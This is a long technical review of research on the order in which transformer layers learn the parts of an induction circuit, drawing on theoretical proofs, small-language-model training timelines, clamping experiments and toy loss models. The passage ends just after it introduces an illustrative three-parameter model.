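The joint-training experiments of Nichani and colleagues don't show the first layer learning before the second either. They trained the full model, including the output map, on sequences of 20 tokens with an alphabet of ten. All trainable weights started at zero, so, as in the model of Muşat and colleagues, the signal described in the proof could appear only after the output map and the match had begun to form.

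The final weights had the predicted structure. In a separate test with 20 random graphs and an alphabet of three, an average of 84% of positions' first-layer attention went to their parents. A more standard transformer with extra layers between the attention layers also learned the graph in its first layer. These runs confirm the structure that joint training ends with, but they show only trained weights, so they are not evidence about the order in which the layers learned it.

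*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) applies nearly the same proof to a different architecture. Its main result is that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent prediction from the last k tokens, for any k, by finding earlier occurrences of those k tokens in the same order. The training proof for this single-head design covers only k = 1, the ordinary induction circuit. The trained parameters are one number for each distance that the first layer can look back, shared by all positions, and one number, $a_2$, for the strength of the match.

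The first stage trains the distances, and the second freezes them and trains $a_2$. The proof assumes that the feed-forward network between the layers, which processes each position separately, already works correctly. It also fixes the output map, so it doesn't train the output memory either. As in the earlier proof, the first layer can learn only if the match starts with non-zero strength.

The paper describes its two-stage schedule as a way to make the analysis tractable. The proof even uses a slightly different model in each stage. It leaves out layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors inside the network) in the first stage and restores it in the second. The paper also shows attention maps for k = 3, again taken only after training. In the first layer, attention goes to the last three tokens and increases with distance, as the construction predicts.

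### Three stages for chains with several parents

When a token has several parents, the model also has to learn which earlier tokens to compare. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) study chains in which each token depends on n earlier tokens at fixed distances. The first layer of their model has one head for each distance within a window. A feed-forward network then weights each possible set of distances. The second layer compares the current context with earlier ones and scales the comparison by a single number, a.

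Their schedule has three stages, with only one group of weights moving in each:

1. The feed-forward network learns which set of distances has to match.
2. The positional weights of the first layer learn to focus each head that belongs to this set on its own distance.
3. The scale a grows, and the second layer attends more and more sharply to matching contexts.

The second layer's weighted average of the original tokens is itself the prediction, so the model has no output memory to train.

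The first stage selects the set of distances with the highest modified χ² mutual information, which includes a penalty for large sets. If all contexts are equally common, the penalty divides the information by the vocabulary size for each additional distance. With a three-token vocabulary, adding a distance therefore raises the penalized value only if it more than triples the information before the penalty. The penalty exists because longer contexts match exactly less often, though they give better predictions when they do. For n = 1, the selected set contains only the true parent, which agrees with the result of Nichani and colleagues.

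Chen and colleagues describe the staging as "primarily used for analytical convenience", but they expect the same stages to appear in joint training because the three groups of weights approach their targets at very different rates. In the first stage, the winning set's share of the total weight approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the second, the remaining error in the first layer's attention shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. In the third, a grows rapidly at first, then slows to what they call logarithmic growth.

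These rates don't establish the order, because the first two come from a model in which $a$ is frozen near zero. The feed-forward and first-layer weights change at rates proportional to $a$. The second stage takes time of order $T/a$, and the theorem requires $a$ to start no higher than order $T^{-3/2}$, so the stage lasts for a time of at least order $T^{5/2}$. Once $a$ is allowed to change, it leaves its starting value in a time that doesn't grow with $T$. In the team's simulation, the second stage ran for 50,000 passes over the data and the third for 5,000. If $a$ could change from the beginning, it would probably grow well before the first layer had finished learning, and its growth would speed up the other weights.

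The theorem also assumes that the first layer has nearly finished learning before training starts. Each head must already favour its own distance by a certain margin, which determines which head will learn which distance. With three heads and a window of three tokens, this means each head puts almost 99% of its attention on its own distance. The simulation starts from a weaker preference, about 91%. The second stage therefore sharpens copying that already works, whereas Nichani and colleagues start the first layer from uniform attention.

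Chen and colleagues also trained a fuller version of the model without stages, on chains where each token depends on the two tokens before it. Each head began with about 57% of its attention on its own distance. The model initially favoured the wrong set, distances 2 and 3. The correct set later overtook it and the loss dropped sharply, though the correct set ended with only about 60% of the total weight. The first-layer weights are shown only before and after training, so it's unclear whether they grew before or after a.

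### A 4-gram rule before the induction circuit

Wang et al. (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, use staged training to study a different transition. Their model has to learn a simple 4-gram rule and an induction circuit at the same time, and they ask which it learns first. A 4-gram rule predicts the next token from the last three tokens and ignores the rest of the context. They chose a 4-gram because a shorter rule would need only the current token and the previous one, which the first layer of an induction circuit already provides.

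The inputs are random numbers instead of tokens, and the target has two components. The 4-gram component is the number that comes two places before the last one. The induction component is a weighted average of earlier numbers, in which a number gets more weight if the number before it matches the last number in the sequence.

The first training stage changes only the first layer's single trainable weight, which sets how steeply attention falls with distance. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight grows without limit, so each position ends up carrying exactly the number before it. The second stage freezes the first layer and trains the second layer's two heads. One head uses relative position to learn the 4-gram rule, and the other learns to do the matching for the induction circuit.

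All weights start at the same small positive value σ, because the gradient would vanish at zero. The team again chooses the order in which the layers train, and supports this choice by citing earlier layerwise analyses, including those of Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. In this task, the first layer may be able to learn without the match, because the 4-gram head also uses the numbers that the first layer carries.

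The order of the two solutions is a result, because all the second-layer weights move together. The proof divides the second stage into four phases. In the first, the error on the 4-gram component falls to 1% of its initial value or less, while at least 99% of the error on the induction component remains. This phase takes a time that doesn't grow with the sequence length T. Then comes a plateau, whose length is of the order of

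$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,T\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

where α is the weight of the 4-gram component relative to the induction component, and w sets the strength of the match in the target. After the plateau, the induction error drops quickly, and finally both errors converge to zero.

The plateau has two causes. First, the strength of the match is the product of a query weight and a key weight, which remain equal throughout training. Each can grow only in proportion to its current size, so both take a long time to rise from σ, whereas the positional weight of the 4-gram head moves at a steady rate from the start. Second, the induction component makes up a much smaller part of the loss, by a factor of order T, because an average of many random numbers is usually close to zero.

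This is the only one of the four proofs that trains the output memory. In the matching head, a separate value weight controls how strongly the retrieved average reaches the output. Like γ in the model of Muşat and colleagues, this weight can start learning without a match. A calculation from the loss gives it a settling time of order T. The match takes about $(1+\alpha)^2\log(1/\sigma)/w^2$ times as long. In the run that Wang and colleagues plot, with α = 1, σ = 0.01 and w = 0.49, this factor is about 77, ignoring constants.

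The model therefore learns the previous-token memory first, then the output memory and finally the matching memory. The training schedule puts the previous-token memory first, but the gradients cause the model to learn the output memory before the matching memory, as in top-down order. The team's plotted run covers only the second stage. Their other experiments, including those on transformers trained on natural language, address the transition from n-gram rules to induction rather than the order of the layers.

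## Small language models: when previous-token heads appear relative to induction heads

When a language model trains on ordinary text, all its layers learn together rather than in an order chosen by the experimenter. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed timeline. It tracked the attention heads of a small transformer throughout training on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. First-layer heads began attending to the previous token before any second-layer head behaved like an induction head. This is consistent with the first layer learning before the second, but the study's scores measure attention rather than the weights that produce it. Ordinary text also gives the first layer a reason to learn, which most toy tasks remove.

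### Five stages in a two-layer model

The model has about 3 million weights, two attention layers with eight heads each, and no feed-forward layers. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Labels such as 0:1 give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 0:1 is the second head of the first layer. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 became previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 became induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the same model, classifies these heads the same way.

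Hoogland and colleagues scored the heads on random tokens so that familiar phrases could not affect the result. The previous-token score is the average attention a head gave from the last position to the one before it, over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. For the prefix-matching score, they placed "a b" in a random sequence of 128 tokens, repeated "a" in the later half, and measured how strongly a head attended from the second "a" to an earlier token. The paper's appendix gives that token as the first "a", although an induction head should attend to the "b" after it. This is probably a mistake, since the paper cites Olsson and colleagues' score, which measures attention to "b".

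The team divided training into stages at the points where a measure called the local learning coefficient levelled off. The table shows what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Predictions | First-layer heads | Second-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one | No change reported | No change reported |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Previous-token scores rise slightly in some heads | Future induction heads start to read from future previous-token heads |
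| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | No separate change reported | Scores of 0:1 and 0:4 climb | No rise in prefix matching reported |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | It predicts much better late in a text than early on | Scores of 0:1 and 0:4 keep climbing | Prefix-matching scores of 1:6 and 1:7 rise |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found | No significant change found |

Previous-token attention therefore began to rise roughly 2,000 steps before the induction heads appeared, or earlier if we count the slight rise in LM2. It was still far from fully developed when they appeared, since it kept growing through LM4. The loss and the local learning coefficient showed the same first four stages in five runs with different random seeds, but the head scores come only from the main run.

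The order in which these attention patterns appear doesn't show whether the weights grew top-down or bottom-up. In the scalar model of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token pattern also becomes sharp first, even though the matching memory starts growing earlier.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked one measure taken directly from the weights, the K-composition score. It estimates how strongly the keys of a second-layer head depend on what a first-layer head writes into the residual stream:

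$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}$$

$W_{QK}^{(2)}$ combines the query and key weights of the second-layer head, $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ combines the value and output weights of the first-layer head, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the second-layer head reads from the directions that the first-layer head writes to.

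The future circuit's K-composition scores began to rise in LM2. The paper says this happened before any measurable change in attention patterns, although it reports the first slight rise in previous-token attention in the same stage. The connection between the layers was therefore forming well before the induction heads became visible. However, a high K-composition score doesn't show that the second layer matches identical tokens. The layer could equally be using the first head's output for another purpose, so it's uncertain when the matching memory began to form.

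### A complexity measure for single heads

To follow individual heads more closely, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure that had defined the stages. (This is a different team from the one behind *How Transformers Get Rich*.)

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Take all weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within t of the checkpoint's loss, and call their volume V(t). The coefficient describes how much this volume shrinks when the tolerance is cut in half:

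$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose there are two weights, x and y, and the loss is x². The loss is at most t when x is between −√t and √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, or 2^(1/2), so x contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. Changing y has no effect on the loss, so y contributes nothing. A model's coefficient is higher when more of its weights have to be set precisely.

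The refined version measures the same thing for part of the model or for a particular kind of data. The weight-refined version lets only one head's weights vary, and the data-refined version computes the loss on a chosen type of text, such as computer code. Wang and colleagues combined the two to measure how much information a head held about code.

Wang and colleagues could not calculate the volumes directly, so they moved the weights around each checkpoint with a noisy form of gradient descent and recorded how much the loss rose on average. The definition assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

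The curves of all heads started out similar and then diverged by type. Given only the curves, a clustering algorithm put the previous-token heads, the induction heads and the other types into separate groups. This supports the classification, but it doesn't show when the previous-token memory formed. A rising coefficient means that a head's weights need to be more precise, but it doesn't show what the head does.

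The measure did show a gap between the two induction heads, with the coefficient of 1:6 on code peaking several thousand steps after that of 1:7. To check this, the team replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the earlier tokens in a text still helped the model predict later ones. This improvement came at about the time 1:6 peaked when they disabled 1:7, and earlier, at about the time 1:7 peaked, when they disabled 1:6.

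The two induction heads formed at least as far apart in time as the lead of the previous-token heads, so the measured lead depends heavily on which induction head we use. The first to form, 1:7, is the better choice. The first layer was already supplying previous tokens to 1:7 by the time 1:6 formed, so we can't use 1:6's date to tell which layer had to learn first.

The stage boundaries are also less exact than they appear in the table. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with slightly different settings, LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 on several datasets. They attribute most of this shift to the settings rather than the data.

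### How text rewards the first layer without a match

This model's small vocabulary splits "Linux" into the tokens "L", "in" and "ux". Many tokens can follow "in", and "ux" is an unlikely one. A head that also attends to the "L" can make "ux" much more likely. It doesn't need an earlier "Linux" in the text, because the model can store the rule in its weights during training.

Because of this, first-layer attention to the previous token reduces the loss even without a second-layer match. Under uniform attention, a head at position 500 gives the preceding "L" only 0.2% of its attention. If the head attends more to the "L", it passes a stronger "L" signal through the residual stream to the unembedding, and the loss falls.

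The toy tasks with lists of items and labels, or with a new Markov chain for every sequence, remove this benefit because they contain no fixed phrases to remember. In these tasks, a first-layer head is useful only if it helps a later match, whereas in text it can be useful from the start.

The early stages of the two-layer model fit this explanation. Hoogland and colleagues removed the position vectors from the model at different checkpoints. Before step 900, this made almost no difference to the loss, so the model had not yet learned to use token order. The difference then grew during LM2, while predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improved. In this stage, the model learned to predict the later pieces of words such as "Linux" and "Python."

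During LM3 and LM4, the model became better at predicting the pieces of "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel after the name had appeared once. The induction circuit could help because the information needed for the prediction was earlier in the text. The model could complete familiar words thousands of steps before it became good at repeating unfamiliar ones.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ablations, which disable a head to see what gets worse. At step 8,500, just before prefix matching rose, they replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that suffered most. They conclude that heads 0:1 and 0:4 began as simple n-gram heads, which help predict common token sequences. By the end of training, the same heads mainly supported induction. Both heads' previous-token scores were already rising at step 8,500, so the heads seem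 to have been attending to the previous token and using it to predict familiar phrases.

A second test used a trained one-layer transformer to generate the target predictions. This kind of transformer can't contain an induction circuit, so the test measures how much information each head has about simpler patterns. Early in training, the results resembled those for ordinary text. The two sets of results diverged from around LM3, and the heads that became previous-token heads had some of the largest relative falls in information about the simpler patterns. This suggests that these heads gradually shifted from a simpler function to their role in the circuit.

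The heads that later became induction heads also helped predict simple token sequences at step 8,500, but this did not necessarily train the matching memory. Predicting "ux" from "L" requires attention to "L", which helps train a previous-token head, but it doesn't require comparing the current token with a copy carried forward by another head. A second-layer head can therefore get better at predicting familiar phrases without getting closer to a general match.

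This evidence has three weaknesses. The classification considers only the predictions that each ablation hurts most, and assigns each head to the pattern that explains the largest share of them, even if much remains unexplained. The worked examples from step 8,500, such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", come from head 0:7, which later helped match brackets. More importantly, the ablations don't prove that helping with familiar phrases caused these heads to learn previous-token attention.

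A stronger test would be to train the model with first-layer heads unable to influence the output directly but still able to supply keys to the second layer. If the previous-token heads then formed much later, they probably form early in ordinary training because they help predict familiar phrases.

Olsson and colleagues used an ablation that comes close to separating these two uses in trained models. It removes a head's contribution to the output but keeps its effect on the attention patterns of later heads. Ablating a previous-token head this way would leave the induction circuit's matching intact and show what else the head does. They ran this test on every head in their small models, at 200 checkpoints per model. For most heads other than induction heads, removing the head seemed to increase the benefit from earlier context. They suggest that these heads help with ordinary predictions,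 and that when those predictions get worse, the model has more to gain from copying. But this result describes most heads as a group, so we can't tell from it how much the previous-token heads contributed.

### Keys that already include the previous token

Olsson and colleagues also changed the transformer so that it no longer needed a first-layer head to carry tokens forward. In their "smeared key" design, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

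$$k'_j = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own mixing share m, between 0 and 1. In the sequence "c a b d a", a head with m near 0 gives position 3 the key for a instead of the key for b. The final a can then match position 3 and retrieve b. With m at 1/2, the final a would also match the two positions that hold a, so training has to lower m to suppress those matches.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the strong in-context learning that they otherwise lack. Two-layer models developed it earlier than normal two-layer models did. (The main text also mentions larger models, but the paper's details say that it presents smeared-key results only for one and two layers.)

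The earlier timing suggests that the first layer was still delaying the circuit in the normal models. If previous-token heads had been complete long before the rest of the circuit, supplying their function should have made little difference. This agrees with Hoogland and colleagues' timeline, in which previous-token attention was still growing while induction heads formed.

But the result doesn't settle which part the model learns first. Smeared keys remove one part the model has to learn, so the circuit should be complete sooner whether the model normally learns that part first (bottom-up order) or last (top-down order). The same is true if the parts develop together and each helps the others.

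Smearing the keys also makes matching easier. In a normal induction circuit, the second-layer head has to match a copy of the previous token that a first-layer head has transformed. With smeared keys, the head uses the same key weights for the previous token as for the current one, so it doesn't need to learn how another head encodes its copies. We therefore can't attribute the whole speed-up to the previous-token memory.

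### Later studies mostly time the induction head

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on a billion tokens of English web text to find out what determines when induction heads appear. The smallest had two layers and 50 million weights. They fitted a line with several straight segments to the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point at which induction heads emerged.

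This point depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence), but not significantly on the size of the model. The number of training tokens at emergence was approximately

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 410 million with a batch size of 512. The point in training when previous-token heads appear in one study therefore can't be compared with the point when induction heads appear in another unless the training settings are similar.

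The formula gives the timing only for the second-layer head. The paper's three metrics cover prefix matching, a head's direct contribution to the correct output, and how well the model completes repeated sequences. None of them measures attention to the previous token.

Some of the runs could be used to test whether familiar phrases are enough to produce previous-token heads. Induction heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained repeated token pairs. These models could still benefit from knowing the previous token. If they developed previous-token heads, the training signal for those heads could not have depended on a working induction head.

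*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also provides timelines for the later part of the circuit, tracking heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts through the training of two language models with about 7 billion weights each. These timelines don't cover previous-token heads.

For larger models, the first available checkpoint may come too late to show which heads form first. Aoyama and colleagues note that checkpoints for the OLMo models start at about 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have emerged, but *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* dates the induction circuit in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens. The dates may differ because that study requires a head to pass a high selectivity threshold, while Aoyama and colleagues use the point where induction starts to rise. Neither date shows whether previous-token heads formed earlier.

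The same 2026 study found that the heads in an induction circuit changed during training in the models it examined. Of the heads that appeared in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third appeared in both. Some strong early induction heads weakened, and others replaced them. This could be a problem for any timeline that selects heads by their final role, as Hoogland and colleagues do for their two-layer model. If an earlier head performed the same role and then stopped, its successor's score would give too late a date for when that role was first filled.

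Attention scores also don't measure the output memory. Aoyama and colleagues do measure how much a head's output favours the correct token, and in their example this rises at about the same time as prefix matching. But even a fully learned output memory would score poorly under uniform attention, because the output can clearly favour the correct token only if the head also attends to it. We therefore can't tell from the simultaneous rise when the model learned the output memory.

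## The case for parts that rise together

The whole induction circuit seemed to form at once in the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained. They measured how much a model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The gain stayed below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training, even in models of very different sizes. The training loss had a bump in the same window, the only point where its decline didn't steadily slow. One-layer models, which can't contain an induction circuit, had no bump and never gained much from context.

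When a circuit appears this suddenly, its parts may depend on each other so closely that they have no meaningful order. Reddy's measurements fit this view, since attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label appeared together when accuracy jumped. The best evidence for close dependence comes from Singh and colleagues, who gave the network some finished parts of the circuit and watched it learn the rest.

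### Why a product of parts is learned suddenly

If neither the first-layer head nor the second-layer head lowers the loss alone, gradient descent has little reason to improve either. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three vectors have to combine into the right product. With a single number for each part, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - abc)^2$$

When all three numbers are zero, changing one or two of them leaves the product at zero. When all three are 0.01, the product is one millionth, so a small change to any one of them barely changes the loss.

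The plateau gets much shorter if some parts are already in place. Suppose every unfinished part starts at 0.01, every finished part stays at 1, and training follows gradient flow. The product then takes about 99 units of time to reach half its target with three parts left to learn, 4.6 with two, and 0.7 with one. With three parts left, the loss takes 97 units to fall by 10%, and the product then rises from 5% to 50% of its target in less than two more. With one part left, the loss decays exponentially from the start, without a plateau.

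The toy loss treats its three factors alike, so if they start equal, they stay equal and none comes first. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) found that a real induction circuit is less symmetrical by deleting parts of a trained two-layer model. Three of the four authors also worked on the item-label proof, and the paper uses α, β and γ for the same parts. The model had to complete a pair of tokens after seeing four pairs in the context. The accuracy column is for pairs the model couldn't have memorised.

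| Parts kept | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75% | 1.03 |
| Previous-token and matching memory (α, β) | 0% | 4.38 |
| Previous-token and output memory (α, γ) | 5% | 3.99 |
| Matching and output memory (β, γ) | 3% | 7.47 |

Accuracy collapses whichever part is missing, but the losses differ, much as the five-token example suggests. Without the output memory, the loss is exactly what guessing evenly among the 80 vocabulary tokens would give (ln 80, or 4.38). Without the matching memory, it is slightly lower. Without the previous-token memory, it is far higher, presumably because the model assigns high probability to the queried token itself.

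This last result makes a long lead for the matching memory less likely. A weak match can help even if the first layer is untrained, but a strong one does more harm than good, at least in this model. The matching memory could therefore grow to full strength only after the previous-token memory had developed. The output memory doesn't have this restriction, because it already helps under uniform attention.

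### Supplying finished parts during training

Singh and colleagues looked for the toy model's behaviour in their picture-labelling task. Each input consists of two labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a repeat of one of them. The standard setting has 50 characters and five labels, and the labels change from one input to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. After its plateau at 50% accuracy, the network jumped to 99.99% and also learned to handle characters it had never seen in training.

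The team calls its method clamping. On every training sequence, the program replaces the network's own value for one step with the value a perfect version of that step would produce. Gradient descent then updates the weights behind the remaining steps. To clamp matching, for example, the program sets a second-layer head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else.

The team found that freezing finished weights, though simpler than clamping, gave misleading results. They froze the first layer of a trained network and trained a new second layer on top. The new layer learned much faster if it began from the same random weights as the original second layer. It has to find the directions in which the first layer writes, and these depend on the random start. The first layer had apparently adapted to the second layer it was trained with, a sign that the two depend closely on each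 other. Clamping avoids this problem because it fixes a step's output but not the weights that produce it.

For the main experiments, the team kept only one second-layer head, the one that became the strongest induction head in the full network. The table lists what they supplied and how the loss behaved.

| Supplied in perfect form | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
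| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Copying forward, matching memory, output memory | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and copying forward | Matching memory, output memory | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Output memory | Previous-token attention, copying forward, matching memory | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention, copying forward and output memory | Matching memory | Close to exponential |
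| Perfect attention to the correct label | Output memory | Smooth and exponential |

The curves closely match the toy model. With two or more parts left to learn, the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, and with only one left it falls smoothly. This is good evidence that the drop occurs because learning each part depends on progress in the others. However, the team never supplied both second-layer parts and left only the first-layer part to learn, so the claim that the loss would also fall smoothly in that case is based on analogy with the other two parts.

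In another experiment, the team fixed how strongly the head's attention favoured the correct label. The output memory learned smoothly when the preference was clear, and more slowly as it weakened. When the head attended equally to both labels, the usual plateau returned, and the network solved the task with its other heads. The output memory can therefore learn from a partial match.

### Why finished previous-token attention made little difference

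In the second row of the table, supplying the previous-token memory from the start moved the drop only slightly, sometimes earlier and sometimes later, depending on which first-layer heads the team clamped. This is surprising because if the memory were the last part to develop, as in top-down order, supplying it from the start should make the drop happen earlier.

The short input may explain this. The first label's position can attend to only two tokens, and the second label's to four. An untrained first layer with uniform attention therefore already carries the preceding character to the first label at a strength of 1/2 and to the second at 1/4. If the final character repeats the first one, the labels match it at strengths of 1/2 and 1/4. If it repeats the second, the strengths are 0 and 1/4. The correct label has the stronger match in both cases, so a second-layer head that attended only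 to labels could in principle solve the task without any previous-token memory. In a text of hundreds of tokens, uniform attention would carry the preceding character only weakly, so fully learned previous-token attention should matter more.

Olsson and colleagues saw the circuit form earlier with smeared keys, but these also made matching easier. The third row of Singh and colleagues' table is a closer comparison, because the second layer received the previous token separately from everything else in the residual stream, and the drop became much shorter. In both studies, some of the gain may come from making the copied token easy to read rather than from the attention pattern, though the tasks are too different to say how much.

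### Slowest alone and last in training

Clamping also shows which part delays the circuit on different data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, the drop came later. The matching memory took longer to learn on its own, while the output memory did not. When they increased the number of labels, the drop also came later, but the output memory caused the delay. These results make sense if both parts are associative memories, because more characters require a finer match and each new label adds a pair for the output memory to store. The scalars β and γ can't show this effect.

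The team reports broadly the same results for five random starts, although networks sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. They didn't test how the data affects the first-layer part on its own, so this ranking excludes that part.

The part that learns most slowly alone doesn't have to be the last to appear in normal training. In a clamped run, everything else works from the start, but in a normal run each part has to learn from the unfinished output of the others. For example, when the team trained networks with only one second-layer head, Head 1 was the third slowest of the eight, yet in the full network it was the second to become an induction head.

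The team also measured progress during normal training, which is closer to a test of order. At each checkpoint, they replaced one attention pattern with a perfect one and recorded the loss. The loss fell earlier with perfect attention to the correct label than with perfect attention to the previous token. They conclude that the model learns the output memory faster than the other group of steps. But that group includes copying forward, matching and the output memory itself, so it could hardly have been ready sooner.

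During the plateau at 50% accuracy, the network guesses between the two labels in the input, so it must already be turning labels into predictions. This looks like better evidence for an early output memory, but some of the guesses may have come directly from the first layer, bypassing the second-layer output memory. When the team cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, the loss rose at checkpoints before the drop, but hardly at all at the end of training. They suggest that the early heads used skip-trigrams, rules that predict a token from the current token and one earlier token.

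First-layer heads also had a lasting role besides carrying the previous token. Three of the eight had become previous-token heads, and removing them while preserving the second layer's attention patterns left accuracy at 99.85%. Removing the other five in the same way cut it to 34%, so the second-layer heads were evidently retrieving information that those five had written. This may explain why learning slowed severely when the team forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. The output memory in this network therefore depended partly on first-layer heads outside the previous-token memory, which makes the parts harder to separate.

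### Competition between whole circuits

Musat and colleagues treat the circuit as one unit that competes with other solutions. In their two-layer model, the main alternative is δ, a stored association between a token and its usual partner. It needs no context and grows before α, β and γ have changed much. They prove that, with a large vocabulary, once this association is strong, the induction circuit's gradient is multiplied by the fraction of examples the association gets wrong. If the association predicts nine examples in ten correctly, a tenth of the gradient remains.

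Repetition within a sequence has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs twice in a long context, the gradient for the circuit roughly doubles. Both results concern a single combined direction in which α, β and γ all grow, so they help predict when the circuit will form but not which part will grow first.

In a three-layer model, an induction circuit can also compete with other induction circuits. Musat and colleagues trained models with one head per layer, so any two of the three heads could take the first-layer and second-layer roles. A prime marks versions of a part that use a different pair of layers.

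| Layers used | Previous-token memory | Matching memory | Output memory | Start that favours this circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | β | γ | Large β and large β″ |
| 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ | Larger β |
| 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ | Large β″ |

The team gave β and β″ random starting values between 0 and 0.6, set everything else to zero, and trained only these seven numbers. They repeated this several thousand times and tested each circuit alone after training to identify the winner. A map of the results by starting value shows sharp boundaries between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and the other two circuits, but a much less clear boundary between those two.

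The boundaries reflect which parts the circuits share. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 both use α, so progress in one can help the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the second-layer head to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs the same head to match tokens, and one head can't do both well. The largest starting values don't alone determine which circuit wins. A large β favours the circuit in layers 1 and 3 even though that circuit doesn't use β, perhaps because an early match in layer 2 trains the shared previous-token memory. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large β″, which is part of a competing circuit. The team's explanation is that β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which in turn holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

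For 12 of these random starts, the team plots the strength of all seven parts over training and identifies the winning circuit by which parts grow together. They don't discuss whether one part of that circuit consistently leads. The design couldn't settle this, because β and β″ begin above zero while every previous-token and output memory begins at zero. If a matching memory came first in these runs, the starting values could be the reason. The results also come from three-layer models, whereas a two-layer model with one head per layer has only one possible induction circuit.

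Competition still matters in two-layer models with several heads per layer. Singh and colleagues found many-to-many connections between their three previous-token heads and their induction heads, so one first-layer head could serve several second-layer heads. The order of learning is therefore well defined only for a particular pair of heads, as with the two induction heads that Hoogland and colleagues tracked.

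### An order that the loss doesn't show

Researchers who find an order can accept that the parts depend on each other. They argue that the weights can still change in sequence when the loss drops only once, because much of the sequence takes place on the plateau. In the item-label proof, for example, α, β and γ pass their thresholds at clearly different times, but the loss has barely moved by the time the last one does.

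The toy loss shows the same effect if one part learns faster. Suppose all three numbers start at 0.01 and c has ten times the learning rate of a and b. When c reaches 1/2, a and b are still at 0.16, and the loss has fallen by only 2.5%. The loss curve still has just one drop, and clamping would still turn the plateau into a smooth decline as more parts were supplied. The curves Singh and colleagues observed are therefore compatible with the parts rising either in order or together.

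The example also partly supports the view that the parts rise together. c reaches 1/2 after about 40 units of training, and a and b follow only 1.5 units later. In products of this kind, a conserved quantity limits how far one part can get ahead. Researchers can detect such a lead only if they save the model often enough. Olsson and colleagues saved their larger models at step counts that doubled each time, which leaves about one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With that spacing, one part could take almost twice as long as another and still appear to form at the same time.

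*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) models only the first-layer copying step, as a function of the amount of training data rather than training time, so its theory doesn't address the order in which a transformer learns the three parts. But the paper cites an analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer in which the induction head appears in two stages, one taking time proportional to the sequence length L and the other to L². The gap between the stages grows with L, so it should be much easier to see in long sequences than in the five-token inputs used by Singh and colleagues.

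## How the training signal reaches the first layer

Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight only if a small change in that weight would change the loss. In the induction circuit, previous-token attention affects the prediction through the match in the second layer and then through the output memory. The chain rule multiplies the effects of successive steps, so the gradient that reaches the first layer through the circuit is proportional to the strength of the match times the strength of the output memory, and is zero if either is zero.

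Each view about order therefore implies something about this product. In top-down order, the first layer starts learning only after both later parts have grown. Bottom-up order requires the product to be above zero at the start, or previous-token attention to lower the loss in some other way. If the parts grow together, growth in each must speed up growth in the others.

### A model with three numbers

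The model below is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. It is simple enough to compare all these cases by hand. The strength of the correct prediction is

$$f = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{N} + \beta(\delta + \alpha)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)^2$$

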